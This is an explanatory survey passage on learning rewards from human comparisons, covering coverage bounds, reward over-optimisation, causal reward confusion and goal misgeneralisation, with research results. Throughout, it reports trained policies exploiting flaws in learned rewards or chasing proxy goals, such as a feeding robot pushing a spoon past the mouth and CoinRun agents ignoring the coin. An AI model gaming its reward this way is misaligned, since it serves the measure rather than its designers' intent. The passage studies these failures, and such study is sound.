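The second term, conditional value at risk, is the average score over a chosen share of the belief, such as the worst 10%. Suppose the robot from the lava example thinks there is only a 10% chance that lava has a reward of −10. The straight route averages −1 overall and −10 in the worst 10%, while the detour scores −6 on both. The robot takes the detour if λ is below about 0.44 and crosses the lava otherwise.

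Brown and colleagues tried this in a grid where the only demonstration never entered a red square. With λ = 1, the policy took a shortcut through red. With λ = 0, the result again depended on the reference point. A policy scored relative to the demonstrator avoided red. One scored on its own return went through a red square, because ordinary squares might also carry a penalty and the shortcut crossed fewer of them.

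In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) extended the method to trained policies. They inferred rewards for a simulated arm from five comparisons between demonstrations that never entered a certain region. The inferred weight for that region ranged from −1 to +1. In new layouts, the region sometimes lay between the arm and its target. A policy trained on the average reward spent 13.5 of 200 steps in the region and 94.5 at the target. A policy trained with λ = 0.15 spent 1.7 steps in the region and 102.0 at the target.

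The number of steps at the target varied too much between runs for that difference to mean much, but caution evidently did not stop the arm from doing its job. Caution may reduce performance more where there is no other route. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), some cautious planners stayed near the start of a grid and neglected the goal. This problem largely disappeared once the algorithm had learned the reward from a simulated designer's answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect asking the designer questions to be the main remedy, and a robot that can ask about the gold doesn't have to keep avoiding it.

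### Dangers without a feature

A robot can only be cautious about lava if its input distinguishes lava from dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues addressed this objection with a version of Lavaland that had no lava feature. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The written reward was a linear function of these numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target squares. Many other weightings of the numbers would have produced the same behaviour in training, and some of them penalised lava, so the cautious planner still avoided it.

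The results were clearly worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, and the planner then had little reason for caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the method can't be expected to work unless at least one candidate reward is close to the true one. For example, a linear reward on each square's colour values probably could not express what Alice wants.

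In He and Dragan's method, the designer can add a feature later, but only if someone notices that it is missing. The algorithm then computes the new feature for the behaviour that all earlier rewards produced, and updates its belief over the longer list of weights.

Liampas tested new features directly by introducing them over six batches of five environments, with two questions per batch. The robot reached optimal performance after about 40 belief updates, compared with at most 30 when all features were present from the start. However, the reward included a weight for every feature from the beginning, and each feature's value was set to zero until its batch arrived. Each batch involved ten updates, so the robot reached optimal performance before the last two batches had introduced their features. The belief may have covered a limited list of complete rewards, in which case identifying the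 early weights would also have identified the later ones.

The search for edge cases has a similar limit. He and Dragan note that it works best when the development environments include every situation the robot will meet, and that otherwise the robot may fail unexpectedly after deployment. In their test, the deployment environments contained the same kinds of cars and cones as the development set, and the other cars started in a narrower range of positions, so the robot car never met anything comparable to lava.

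## State coverage and what happens when a policy leaves it

Lavaland's training maps contained no lava. More often, the training data includes a dangerous situation but has few examples of it. A reward model can then be badly wrong about that situation while its average error stays low, and a policy trained with that model may end up in the situation much of the time.

### How a small average error grows

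Suppose a reward model has a mean squared error of 0.001 on its training data, and all of the error comes from one region of the environment that makes up 1% of the data. The mean squared error within that region must be 0.1, because 1% of 0.1 is 0.001. If a new policy spends half its time there, the reward model's mean squared error on the states that policy visits is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is 50 times the error on the training data.

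The factor of 50 is the coverage coefficient. Let d_π(s, a) be the share of its time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, and d_data(s, a) the share of the data with that state and action. Then

C = max over s and a of d_π(s, a) / d_data(s, a)

In the example C is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, provided that neither the policy nor the data favours particular spots within the region. Each state and action contributes at most C times as much to the policy's error as to the error on the data, so

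mean squared error under π ≤ C × mean squared error on the data

If the policy does something that never occurs in the data, C is infinite, and a low error on the data gives no guarantee about the error on the policy's behavior. This problem comes from a lack of data, unlike the ambiguities that remain no matter how long an expert acts in one environment.

Training makes the problem worse because it favours overestimates. A squared error of 0.1 corresponds to a reward error of about 0.32 per step. If the region's true reward is 0.3 per step and the reward model estimates 0.62, training will steer the policy there instead of to a region worth 0.5. An underestimate would have kept the policy away, and the policy would have missed only the reward available there.

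Changes in behaviour also multiply over many steps, so even small ones can make a long sequence of actions far more or less likely. If the policy that collected the data turned left 10% of the time at each of three junctions, one run in 1,000 turned left at all three. A policy that always turns left makes that path 1,000 times as likely. If a language model raises the probability of every token in a 100-token reply by 10%, the whole reply becomes about 13,800 times as likely.

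The largest ratio of visits can be too pessimistic, because it doesn't account for how the reward model generalizes to unfamiliar cases. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) instead uses the largest factor by which the squared error can grow between the data and the target policy, for any candidate reward model the learner might choose. Suppose the reward is an unknown weight times the distance travelled, every trip in the data is 1 km long, and the new policy makes 3 km trips. The ratio of visits is infinite, but an error in the weight has three times the effect on a 3 km trip, so the squared error grows by a factor of 9. The factor of 9 holds only if the true reward is proportional to distance up to 3 km.

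### Over-optimisation

A policy is over-optimised when further training still raises the learned reward but the true reward stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a smaller proxy model on comparisons labelled by the gold model, trained a policy against the proxy, and then scored the policy's outputs with the gold model.

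They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point, the reference policy, with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses y that π gives to prompts x

If the new policy gives each of its responses ten times as often as the reference policy did, the KL divergence is log 10 ≈ 2.3. With d = √KL, the gain in gold reward from reinforcement learning follows

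R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The gold reward rises to a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1) and then falls. With α = 1 and β = 1/3, for example, it peaks at d ≈ 7.4, or a KL divergence of about 55, and returns to its starting value by d ≈ 20. Over the same range, the proxy's score kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to d. Gao and colleagues could use one value of α for proxies of all sizes and change only β, which let them predict where the gold reward would peak for a proxy of a given size.

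Policies can be over-optimised even without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a language model's probabilities directly from comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward for DPO and similar methods. The same formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length during training did not remove the over-optimisation.

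How far a policy can safely move also depends on the number of comparisons, M. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, KL)

They derive this from a simple model in which the true reward of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a share p of responses suits a given prompt, the policy can at best pick the winner among about 2pM candidates, which limits its expected gain to

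σ √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

The gain is also at most σ √(2 KL), by a separate argument. The policy should therefore move until its KL divergence is about log(pM), because moving further can't raise the smaller of the two limits. The first limit rises slowly with more data. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. This fit is better than the assumptions of the model behind the law would suggest. That model assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about a third, but real reward models learn features that many responses share. All the responses in the test came from one fixed policy, so the law may need adjusting for more varied data.

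### Collecting fresh comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested reward models trained without fresh queries on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. The models were trained on 700 answers per robotics task and 5,500 per game, and they performed poorly. In Pong, the resulting agent kept rallies going without trying to score. The untrained policy in the first clips would lose many points and win very few, so the reward model probably learned from them that losing a point was bad but not that winning one was good.

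Fresh comparisons lower the coverage coefficient C directly. If 20% of the data comes from the current policy, then everything this policy does is at least a fifth as common in the data as in its own behaviour, so C is at most 5. This bound stops holding as the policy changes, so the comparisons have to continue. Christiano and colleagues collected them at a declining rate, which about halved each time the number of steps doubled. This made the reward model reasonably good from the start and still let it adapt later.

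This schedule was hard to keep with human judges because contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate their answers in narrow parts of the game. Christiano and colleagues list this as one possible reason why a set of human answers on Atari was often only as useful as a set of automated answers 40% smaller.

### Exploring before the first question

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, tried to make the first questions more useful. An untrained policy visits few states, and its clips are hard to judge. In their method the agent therefore explores for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a question. During this phase it earns an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

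r(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

Here s_k is the k-th nearest neighbour of s among the states visited so far. A posture the robot has been in many times has close neighbours and earns little reward, while an unusual one earns more. The agent therefore visits a wider range of states.

PEBBLE also reuses old experience when training the policy. Whenever the reward model changes, it recalculates the reward for every stored step, because otherwise the policy would train on scores from several outdated reward models.

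With 1,400 answers from an automated judge, PEBBLE did as well as training on the true reward in three simulated running and walking tasks. Even with 2,100 answers, a version of the method from Christiano and colleagues did worse than its counterpart trained on the true reward. Adding PEBBLE's exploration phase to this older method improved it on two of the three tasks, so exploration seems to help on its own. In a separate test on a four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards improved results a lot, and exploration improved them further.

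Lee and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips using 50 human answers. Christiano and colleagues had used 900, although nobody compared the two methods under the same conditions. In another test, a two-legged walker trained on the standard hand-written reward earned the top score while using only one leg. When trained with 200 human answers, it learned to walk on both legs.

The exploration reward treats all unfamiliar states alike, including ones that no good policy would visit. A short exploration phase also can't produce a smooth run for people to judge, because the robot hasn't learned to run yet. PEBBLE therefore keeps collecting human judgments as the policy improves.

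### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to adapt the reward model without new answers. A reward model is usually too simple to match human preferences everywhere. Training therefore produces a compromise that suits the original policy's responses but may suit the current policy's badly, and more data from the original policy wouldn't change that.

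Their method gives each old comparison a weight

w = [π_now(a | x) π_now(b | x)] / [π_old(a | x) π_old(b | x)]

where a and b are the two responses to prompt x. If the current policy gives each of them ten times as often as the old one did, the comparison counts 100 times. The old answers remain valid because a person's preference between two texts doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. In expectation, the weighted error equals the error on fresh comparisons from the current policy. In a toy problem with a very small reward model, ordinary training stalled, while three rounds of reweighting and further training led to a nearly optimal policy.

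Weighting the comparisons can't replace missing data. If only ten of 1,000 comparisons come from the region that the new policy favours, those ten will largely determine the new fit. For language models, the weights vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues flattened them, partly by raising them to the power of 0.001. This turns a weight of one million into 1.014, so nearly all comparisons count about the same.

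Even so, the full method did well at summarising posts. With a language model of 1 billion parameters, summaries from ordinary reinforcement learning beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and those from three rounds of the new method 73.6%, as judged by a gold model. A single run with each of several variants shows where the gain may come from:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
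| With a restart of the optimiser and value estimates | 60.0% |
| With the KL penalty measured from a more recent policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

About two thirds of the improvement appeared without any change to the reward model. The weights were also nearly uniform, so the language-model results are weak evidence that reweighting itself helps.

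### Staying near the reference policy

Most training of language models on a reward model includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The policy maximises

average learned reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with a larger β keeping it closer. (This β is unrelated to the one in the over-optimisation formula.) If the comparisons came from the reference policy, the penalty keeps the policy near the data, but it limits only the average of the log ratios and not the largest ratio.

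*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a policy can differ from the reference policy even when the KL divergence between them is small. With a divergence of only 1, for example, a policy could give some response 10% of the time even though the reference policy gives it 22,000 times less often. A reward model's error on that response would barely show in the reference policy's data.

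A coverage condition limits the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), where π is a policy and π_ref is the reference policy. Full coverage requires the ratio to stay below a fixed limit for every possible policy, while partial coverage requires this only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference. Full coverage is unrealistic for language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token replies, so at least one must have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ or less under the reference policy. A policy that always gave that reply would have a ratio of at least 10⁵⁰⁰.

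Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs full coverage to be sure of finding the best policy, while partial coverage is enough for reinforcement learning with a reward model and a KL penalty. For example, suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B half the time each and never gives C, so all the comparisons are between A and B. DPO's training objective depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so a policy that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% scores the same as one that gives A 6%, B 4% and C 90%. The KL penalty would rule out the second policy because the reference never gives C.

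In this comparison, the reinforcement learning policy generates new responses during training, and a reward model fitted to a fixed dataset scores them without any new human answers. The new responses also let the algorithm calculate the KL penalty on the policy's current behaviour. Song and colleagues' HyPO adds such a penalty to DPO, and it did better than plain DPO at summarising and general chat.

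### What new answers add for language models

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical result for the case where someone does label new responses. The language model generates a batch of response pairs, a judge compares them, DPO updates the model, and the updated model generates the next batch. This is on-policy learning because each batch comes from the current policy.

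If the batches are large enough, each one brings the policy closer to the target, and a policy closer to the target has better coverage of it. The next batch is then more informative. To reach an error of ε in the policy's parameters, the number of comparisons grows roughly as

- C / ε² for any method that uses only responses from the starting policy, in the worst case
- C log(1/ε) for on-policy DPO

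Here C measures how well policies near the target cover the relevant features of the target's responses. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 requires 100 times as many comparisons with fixed data, but only twice as many with on-policy data.

The required size of the first batch still depends on the starting policy's coverage. Kim and colleagues also assume that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that a linear function of known features can describe the best policy. Under these assumptions, they give an alternative that adds responses chosen before training to spread across the features. It needs only two rounds and does not depend on the starting policy's coverage, so well-chosen data can largely replace repeated on-policy batches.

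Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that on-policy data can also do worse than off-policy data. They used DPO to train three language models on either responses from a fixed public dataset or the model's own responses, with the same automated judge labelling both. The table gives length-corrected win rates on a chat benchmark after one round of training.

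| Model | Before training | Fixed dataset | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

In a second round, the Zephyr model that had trained on the fixed dataset gained 12.5 points from training on its own responses and 3.0 from training on more of the fixed data. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs diverse responses and later benefits more from high-quality ones. Phi-2 did better with the fixed dataset in both rounds, but most of its changes were under two points, so its results are weak evidence for or against that conclusion.

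These results are consistent with the theorem. A weak model rarely writes a good response, and comparing two poor ones may reveal little about what a good one looks like. The fixed dataset can supply good examples until the model's own responses are good enough. This also fits the theorem's requirement for a large first batch, although Sun and colleagues did not measure coverage in those terms.

### Separating reward shift from sampling error

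*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) splits the difference between a policy's score under the learned reward and its true value into three parts. The first is reward shift, which is the reward model's error on the new policy's responses. The second is sampling error, which comes from testing on a limited number of prompts and responses. The third comes from the common practice of clipping extreme values when estimating the KL penalty.

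For rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the reward shift by

C₂ × √(mean squared error on the reward model's data)

C₂ is the square root of the average squared ratio between the policy's visits and the data's, with the average taken over the data. This is usually less pessimistic than the largest ratio. In the example at the start of this section,

C₂ = √(0.01 × 50² + 0.99 × 0.505²) ≈ 5.0

which limits the reward shift to about 0.159. If the reward model overestimated the whole region by the same amount, the actual shift would be 0.158. Using the largest ratio would give a limit of 0.224.

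For n prompts with k responses each, the sampling error is at most

(1 + 2βτ) × [√(log(4/δ) / 2n) + √(log(4/δ) / 2nk)]

where β is the strength of the KL penalty, τ is the clipping limit and δ is the chance that the bound fails. This version is for a policy chosen before anyone draws the test prompts. With β = 0.05, τ = 10, δ = 0.05 and four responses per prompt, the limit is 0.044 for 10,000 prompts and 0.0044 for a million. The limit on reward shift stays at 0.159 in both cases. Someone who tests the policy on more prompts but keeps the same reward model gets a more precise measurement of the wrong quantity.

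### Widening coverage through the environment

Tang and colleagues also show that C₂ is at most the product of two coefficients, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in policy. A KL penalty affects only the policy coefficient. The designer controls the prompt coefficient through the mix of tasks. Suppose 1% of the labelled prompts ask for code and the rest are ordinary chat, but half of the prompts after deployment ask for code. The prompt coefficient is then about 5.0, even if the policy hasn't changed. If code makes up 10% of the labelled prompts, the coefficient falls to about 1.7, and at 50% it is 1.

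In robotics, start states can also limit which states a policy reaches. If a locked door separates two rooms and every run starts in the first, no policy will produce data about the second. Exploration and fresh comparisons can't help, and there is no data from the second room to reweight. The designer has to open the door or start some runs on the other side. In the navigation test by Reddy and colleagues, agents that fell into the trap had trained only on runs that began in the far corner.

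Other states are reachable but very unlikely. If reaching a ledge takes ten particular moves in a row and the robot picks each move at random from four options, about one attempt in a million succeeds. Resetting the simulator to a point near the ledge makes evidence about the ledge easy to collect.

In the example with the region that makes up 1% of the data, suppose 10% of the new data comes from runs that start and stay in that region. The region's share rises to 10.9% and the coverage coefficient falls from 50 to about 4.6. The policy is no safer yet, because the old reward model is just as wrong there as before. But the reward model's mean squared error is 0.011 on the new data, compared with 0.001 on the old data, so the designer is more likely to notice the problem. Training on the new comparisons can then reduce the error in that region.

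Resets have to produce states that can occur. Christiano and colleagues chose not to rely on resets to arbitrary states, because most random states in a complex world are unreachable. A random set of joint angles might put a robot's leg through the floor. Restarting from states saved in earlier runs avoids this, but it can't start a run in a state that no earlier run has reached. Someone also has to put a physical robot in position for each reset, which may be slow or dangerous.

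Ending a run early can also narrow coverage. If every run stops when the robot falls over, nobody can compare good and bad ways of standing up again.

When the number of comparisons is fixed, collecting one from a new region means collecting one fewer elsewhere. Spreading the data evenly over 1,000 equally detailed regions would keep the coverage coefficient at 1,000 or below for every policy, but a bound of 1,000 times the average error is rarely useful. To do better, the designer has to predict where trained policies will go, for example by watching the current policy.

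## Goals and cues that training environments fail to separate

Good coverage doesn't show which of two explanations is right if both fit all the data. In the fixed maze with the green goal in the top right corner, "reach green" and "reach the corner" agree on every run. Suppose the goal then moves and the trained agent still walks to the empty corner. The reward model may have learned to reward reaching the corner, and the policy is correctly maximising that reward. Or the reward may be correct, and the policy may have learned to walk to the corner because this always earned the reward in training. Researchers use the term "goal misgeneralisation" only for the second case, where a policy pursues the wrong goal despite a correct reward.

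A faulty policy and a reward model that has learned the wrong cue can produce the same bad behaviour, but a designer can tell them apart by scoring that behaviour with the reward used in training. The score is high if the reward model has learned the wrong cue and low if only the policy is at fault. Both faults can also occur together.

### Reward models that learn the wrong cue

Causal confusion means that a model relies on something that merely accompanies the true cause in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for causal confusion in reward learning.

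Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones to produce 324 runs of varying quality. A program with access to the true reward compared every pair of runs, which gave 52,326 error-free comparisons. Tien and colleagues fitted a neural network to these comparisons, trained a new policy for a million steps using the network as its reward, and measured how often that policy succeeded.

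| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave the worse policy the higher score. In the feeding task, it gave 277 to the policy trained on the learned reward and 124 to the one trained on the true reward. Training on the learned reward had therefore produced behaviour that the reward model scored highly, and the fault was in the learned reward.

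In the feeding task, nearly all runs bring the spoon to the mouth from the front. Say the spoon's position is −10 when it is 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and +10 when it is 10 cm behind. The true reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth in either direction. As long as the spoon stays in front, a simpler reward that rises with the position ranks runs in the same order as the true reward. Beyond the mouth, the true reward falls while the simpler one keeps rising. The reward model had learned something close to the simpler one, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

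The arm was supposed to reach a target, but it folded up and spun very fast. In the data, joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward, and the reward model had learned a small bonus for it. Spinning produced speeds far outside the range in the data, which made the bonus large. Yet the same reward model correctly ranked runs with a folded arm below successful ones when both came from the original data.

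Accuracy on new comparisons didn't reveal these problems because the new runs came from the same source as the training runs. In tests with simulated user errors, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than one trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy.

More comparisons helped in the feeding task, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. They made little difference in the reaching task and none in the scratching task. Whether more comparisons help depends partly on what determines the reward. A simulated cheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed, and with the largest dataset the reward model correctly ranked the better policy higher.

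Tien and colleagues also tried changing the reward model's inputs. The true reward for reaching doesn't depend on joint angles or speeds, and removing these inputs greatly improved the policy. This didn't work for feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs. When the reward model had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. (The 97% apparently comes from a larger network than the 60% in the table.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without this information, so a reward model may need information that the policy can do without.

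Two remedies from the previous section failed in these tests. A penalty for leaving the training data made the behaviour worse, because the policy also exploited errors in the classifier that computed the penalty. Tien and colleagues then collected fresh comparisons over 50 rounds, using ten runs from the current policy each time. The reward model remained accurate on new comparisons, but the policy still performed poorly. They describe this test as preliminary, and Christiano and colleagues had succeeded with fresh comparisons on other tasks. Still, the result suggests that fresh comparisons do not reliably correct a reward model that has learned a misleading cue.

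Changing the start states might separate the two explanations more directly. If some feeding runs began with the spoon behind the head, the spoon's position would fall in the better runs, so a reward that always rises with position would not match the ranking of those runs.

### Matching new objects by intent

The misleading cue can also be a type of object. Someone shows a robot how to pack a bag for an art class by putting in a paintbrush, and the robot learns a reward for packing paintbrushes when the person meant art supplies in general. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, leave the learned reward alone and change the description of the new scene instead:

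1. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with other runs in the same scenes, such as those of a shortest-path planner, and writes down what the person seems to want, for example "pack art supplies".
2. In a new scene, the language model judges whether each object is relevant to that intent.
3. It relabels each relevant object as the training object with the same role, and every other object as a distractor. Modelling clay becomes a paintbrush, and a toothbrush becomes a distractor.
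4. The original reward function scores the relabelled scene.

The tests covered four tabletop tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping up a spill, packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer. Amin, Dennler and Bobu report over 50 unseen objects, but their dataset description gives over 50 in total, split into training and test objects for each task. They measured how often the reward was higher for whichever of two runs the person would prefer. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20% for the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% for the other two.

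The other methods matched objects by their appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or by asking the language model without telling it the intent. Matching by appearance tended to confuse a paintbrush with a broomstick, and matching by wording tended to confuse it with a toothbrush. Both tended to miss modelling clay. When packing with a real robot arm, GIFT also favoured the clay over three objects that were not art supplies.

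GIFT adds no evidence about what the person wants. A demonstration with a paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies", and only the first includes clay. The language model uses common sense to infer the intent, which often works because people's intentions are fairly predictable. But it may choose an intent that is too broad or too narrow, and GIFT has no way to abstain when the language model is uncertain. Amin, Dennler and Bobu prove a limit on the error that relabelling can cause, but the proof assumes that objects the language model treats as similar should receive similar rewards.

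The tests also supplied a name for every object, but a robot with a camera would sometimes misidentify objects. GIFT relabels objects but keeps their positions, so it would not correct a reward that favours a spoon behind the patient's head.

### Policies that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents perform on levels they have never seen. The obstacles vary widely between levels, but the coin is always at the right end.

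Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end, generally ignoring the coin. They scored poorly even though the reward was correct throughout.

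A success rate can hide an agent's failure to learn the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later attempt to solve the problem, an ordinary agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. The coin is often on the way, so a baseline agent also got it in 55.5%. The ordinary agent didn't seek out the coin and kept running past it.

Langosco and colleagues argue that two conditions are necessary for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new environments, since otherwise it would get stuck there. There must also be a proxy goal that correlates with the true goal in training but diverges from it later. Even when both conditions hold, the agent might still learn the true goal. The researchers expect agents to favour proxies that are easier to learn or that provide more frequent feedback.

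An experiment with keys and chests illustrates the effect of frequent feedback. The agent needs a key to open each chest and earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test reversed this ratio, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, it went to the gem 89% of the time. It is unclear which choice is wrong, because nothing in training indicated whether the designer cared about colour or shape.

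The learning algorithm in these experiments also trains a value estimate, a prediction of how much reward will follow from a given state. In CoinRun, the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on this estimate, which was highest at the wall where the level ends. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 runs where it reached the wall, it kept moving right, even though the value estimate had peaked just before the wall. The same correct reward had produced a policy that moves right and a value estimate that favours the wall.

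When 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent was much less likely to run past it in the test, and even less likely when the share was larger. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also collected coins everywhere else.

A little variation in training may not be enough to separate a goal from a cue. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear in increasingly large regions around that corner. The agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. Runs with the cheese slightly away from the corner were evidence against the rule "go to the corner", but following that rule still took the agent close to the cheese.

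### Searching for levels where the agent does badly

In CoinRun, the designer could work out which 2% of levels to add because the confusion between the coin and the right end of the level was already known. Unsupervised environment design tries to find useful levels automatically. An algorithm repeatedly chooses new settings for the environment's free parameters to target the policy's current weaknesses.

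Placing level elements at random rarely produces interesting structures, such as long corridors, and a generator that tries to minimize the agent's return tends to build levels that nobody could solve. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis and colleagues instead propose choosing levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best policy's return and the agent's. An impossible level has zero regret because even the best policy earns nothing there.

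Regret is hard to compute because the best return is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a second agent, called the antagonist, in the same levels as the main one, and estimates

regret ≈ antagonist's return − main agent's return

The generator and the antagonist both learn to increase this number, while the main agent learns to reduce it. If agents earn more reward for solving a level faster, the generator gains most from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the main agent can't. The levels therefore start simple and become harder as the main agent improves.

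In two hard, human-designed mazes, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% and 18% of attempts. Agents trained against the generator that minimised their return did so in 10% and 0%, and those trained on random levels never did. These agents all had the right goal and needed better navigation, so the results don't show that regret can correct a wrong goal.

Regret also appeared earlier as a way to choose environments for demonstrations, but there it came from uncertainty about the reward. Here the generator has access to the reward, and regret indicates what the policy hasn't learned.

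### Rare levels that separate the goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, apply this idea to proxy goals. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly under the true goal. A level with the cheese in the corner doesn't distinguish "reach the cheese" from "reach the corner", while a level with the cheese elsewhere usually does.

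Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always walks to the corner is optimal in the other 99%, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average return, it may stop at this policy. After deployment, 90% of levels might be distinguishing, and walking to the corner might lower the return by more than 0.5 in each. The policy's average return would then be more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 below the best possible.

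In general, let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and ε the distance from the optimum at which training may stop. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if

α ≤ ε

then training for the highest average return can produce a policy that fully pursues the proxy. The theorem establishes only that this is possible. Whether it happens depends on which goal the learning algorithm finds easier.

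Their alternative is to minimise the maximum regret:

min over π of max over θ of [ J\*(θ) − J(π, θ) ]

where θ is a level and the difference in brackets is the regret of policy π in it. The maximum doesn't depend on how common a level is. If a corner-seeking policy loses 0.5 in a single level, its maximum regret is at least 0.5, even if that level makes up one in a million. A policy within ε of the best solution to this problem loses at most ε on any mix of the same levels. The proof assumes that the policy can see which level it is in, so that one policy can be optimal in all of them.

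They tested this in three small grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner of a maze. In another, it was usually on a dish, so that "go to the dish" was the proxy. The third was a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested the trained policies only on distinguishing levels. The study compared three ways of choosing training levels:

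- Domain randomisation draws every level from the fixed mix.
- Prioritised level replay also draws from the mix but stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels, which produces more levels of a similar kind.

Agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy in the corner maze and in keys and chests until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. For the cheese on a dish, 1% was enough, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun does not apply to every environment. In the corner maze, agents trained with each regret-based method learned the true goal with 1% distinguishing levels, and some of the methods needed fewer. These methods trained on distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the original mix, as the theory predicts.

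### Where regret-based training failed

The guarantee covers an ideal generator that can find the level with the highest regret, but prioritised level replay can only store a level after drawing it from the original mix. If one level in 100,000 distinguishes the goals, it has to draw 100,000 levels on average to see one. All the practical methods therefore stopped working when distinguishing levels became rare enough. In the main experiments, even ACCEL couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, because the researchers had restricted its edits. When they allowed such edits, ACCEL could learn the true goal even if the original mix contained no distinguishing levels.

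The other difficulty was estimating regret. The standard method in these experiments subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has achieved there. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the agent spends so much time on keys that it has never opened more than one chest. If it now opens one chest every time, the estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although the true regret is about 2. The estimate then gives the generator no basis for keeping the level.

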